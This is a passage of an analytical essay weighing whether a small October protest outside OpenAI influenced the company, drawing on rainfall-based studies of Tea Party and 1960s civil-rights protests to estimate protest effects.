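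An earlier case shows why timing alone is weak evidence that a protest influenced OpenAI. On July 11, Stop the AI Race marched from the company's headquarters to demand a conditional pause. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its most advanced work, citing the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. The march probably mattered less than either of those.

The evidence that the October rally influenced OpenAI is even weaker, because the company had adopted most of its positions before the rally. The November safety rules continued work that OpenAI had described in August and September. If the rally was responsible for those rules, it is hard to explain why it wasn't also responsible for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released at about the same time.

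Public Citizen had probably begun work on its suit before October 20, since lawyers don't usually prepare a case against five large companies in three weeks. The suit and the walkout may both have been responses to the September warnings, in which case they would have occurred close together even if neither influenced the other.

There was also so much AI news that fall that something important was likely to follow any date. The four weeks or so after the rally don't look obviously different from the four weeks before it. The earlier period included the shelved model, the firings, the states' lawsuit and OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases. In the later one, nonprofits sued OpenAI, protesters marched, and the company released a new model and published more safety rules.

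Researchers who study protests try to get around this problem by finding differences in turnout that have nothing to do with politics. The most useful studies concern other movements. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, examined the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. It compared counties where rain kept people at home with counties that had been about equally likely to get rain that day but stayed dry. Since the weather on one afternoon doesn't depend on local opinion, the rallies probably caused the later political differences between the two groups.

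Counties that stayed dry had larger rallies, stronger local Tea Party organizations afterward and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. The economists estimated that each additional protester led to roughly 7 to 14 more Republican votes.

At the same ratio, 24 people in San Francisco would have produced 168 to 336 votes, or at most about a tenth of 1 percent in a House race with 300,000 voters. Even that estimate is probably too high. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and began a movement that ran its own candidates, while the freeze campaign had no party for its supporters to vote for and only two weeks before the election. The study's findings about the longer term are more encouraging, because much of the effect seems to have come from people who stayed involved after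 the first rally. The number of October's participants who return in 2027 may matter more to Irreplaceable than the number who came the first time.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Nonviolent protests also influenced news coverage, public opinion and what members of Congress said about civil rights, especially when the authorities or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968 and found that they probably moved white voters toward the Republicans. The result for nonviolent protests is less certain, because activists may have chosen to protest where opinion was already changing.

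News coverage was central to the effects that Wasow found, and a peaceful weekday rally of two dozen people doesn't attract much coverage. Wynd Kaufmyn's jail sentence got Stop AI onto a national broadcast. Nobody is known to have been arrested outside OpenAI on October 20, and KQED's report is the only known news report from the scene.
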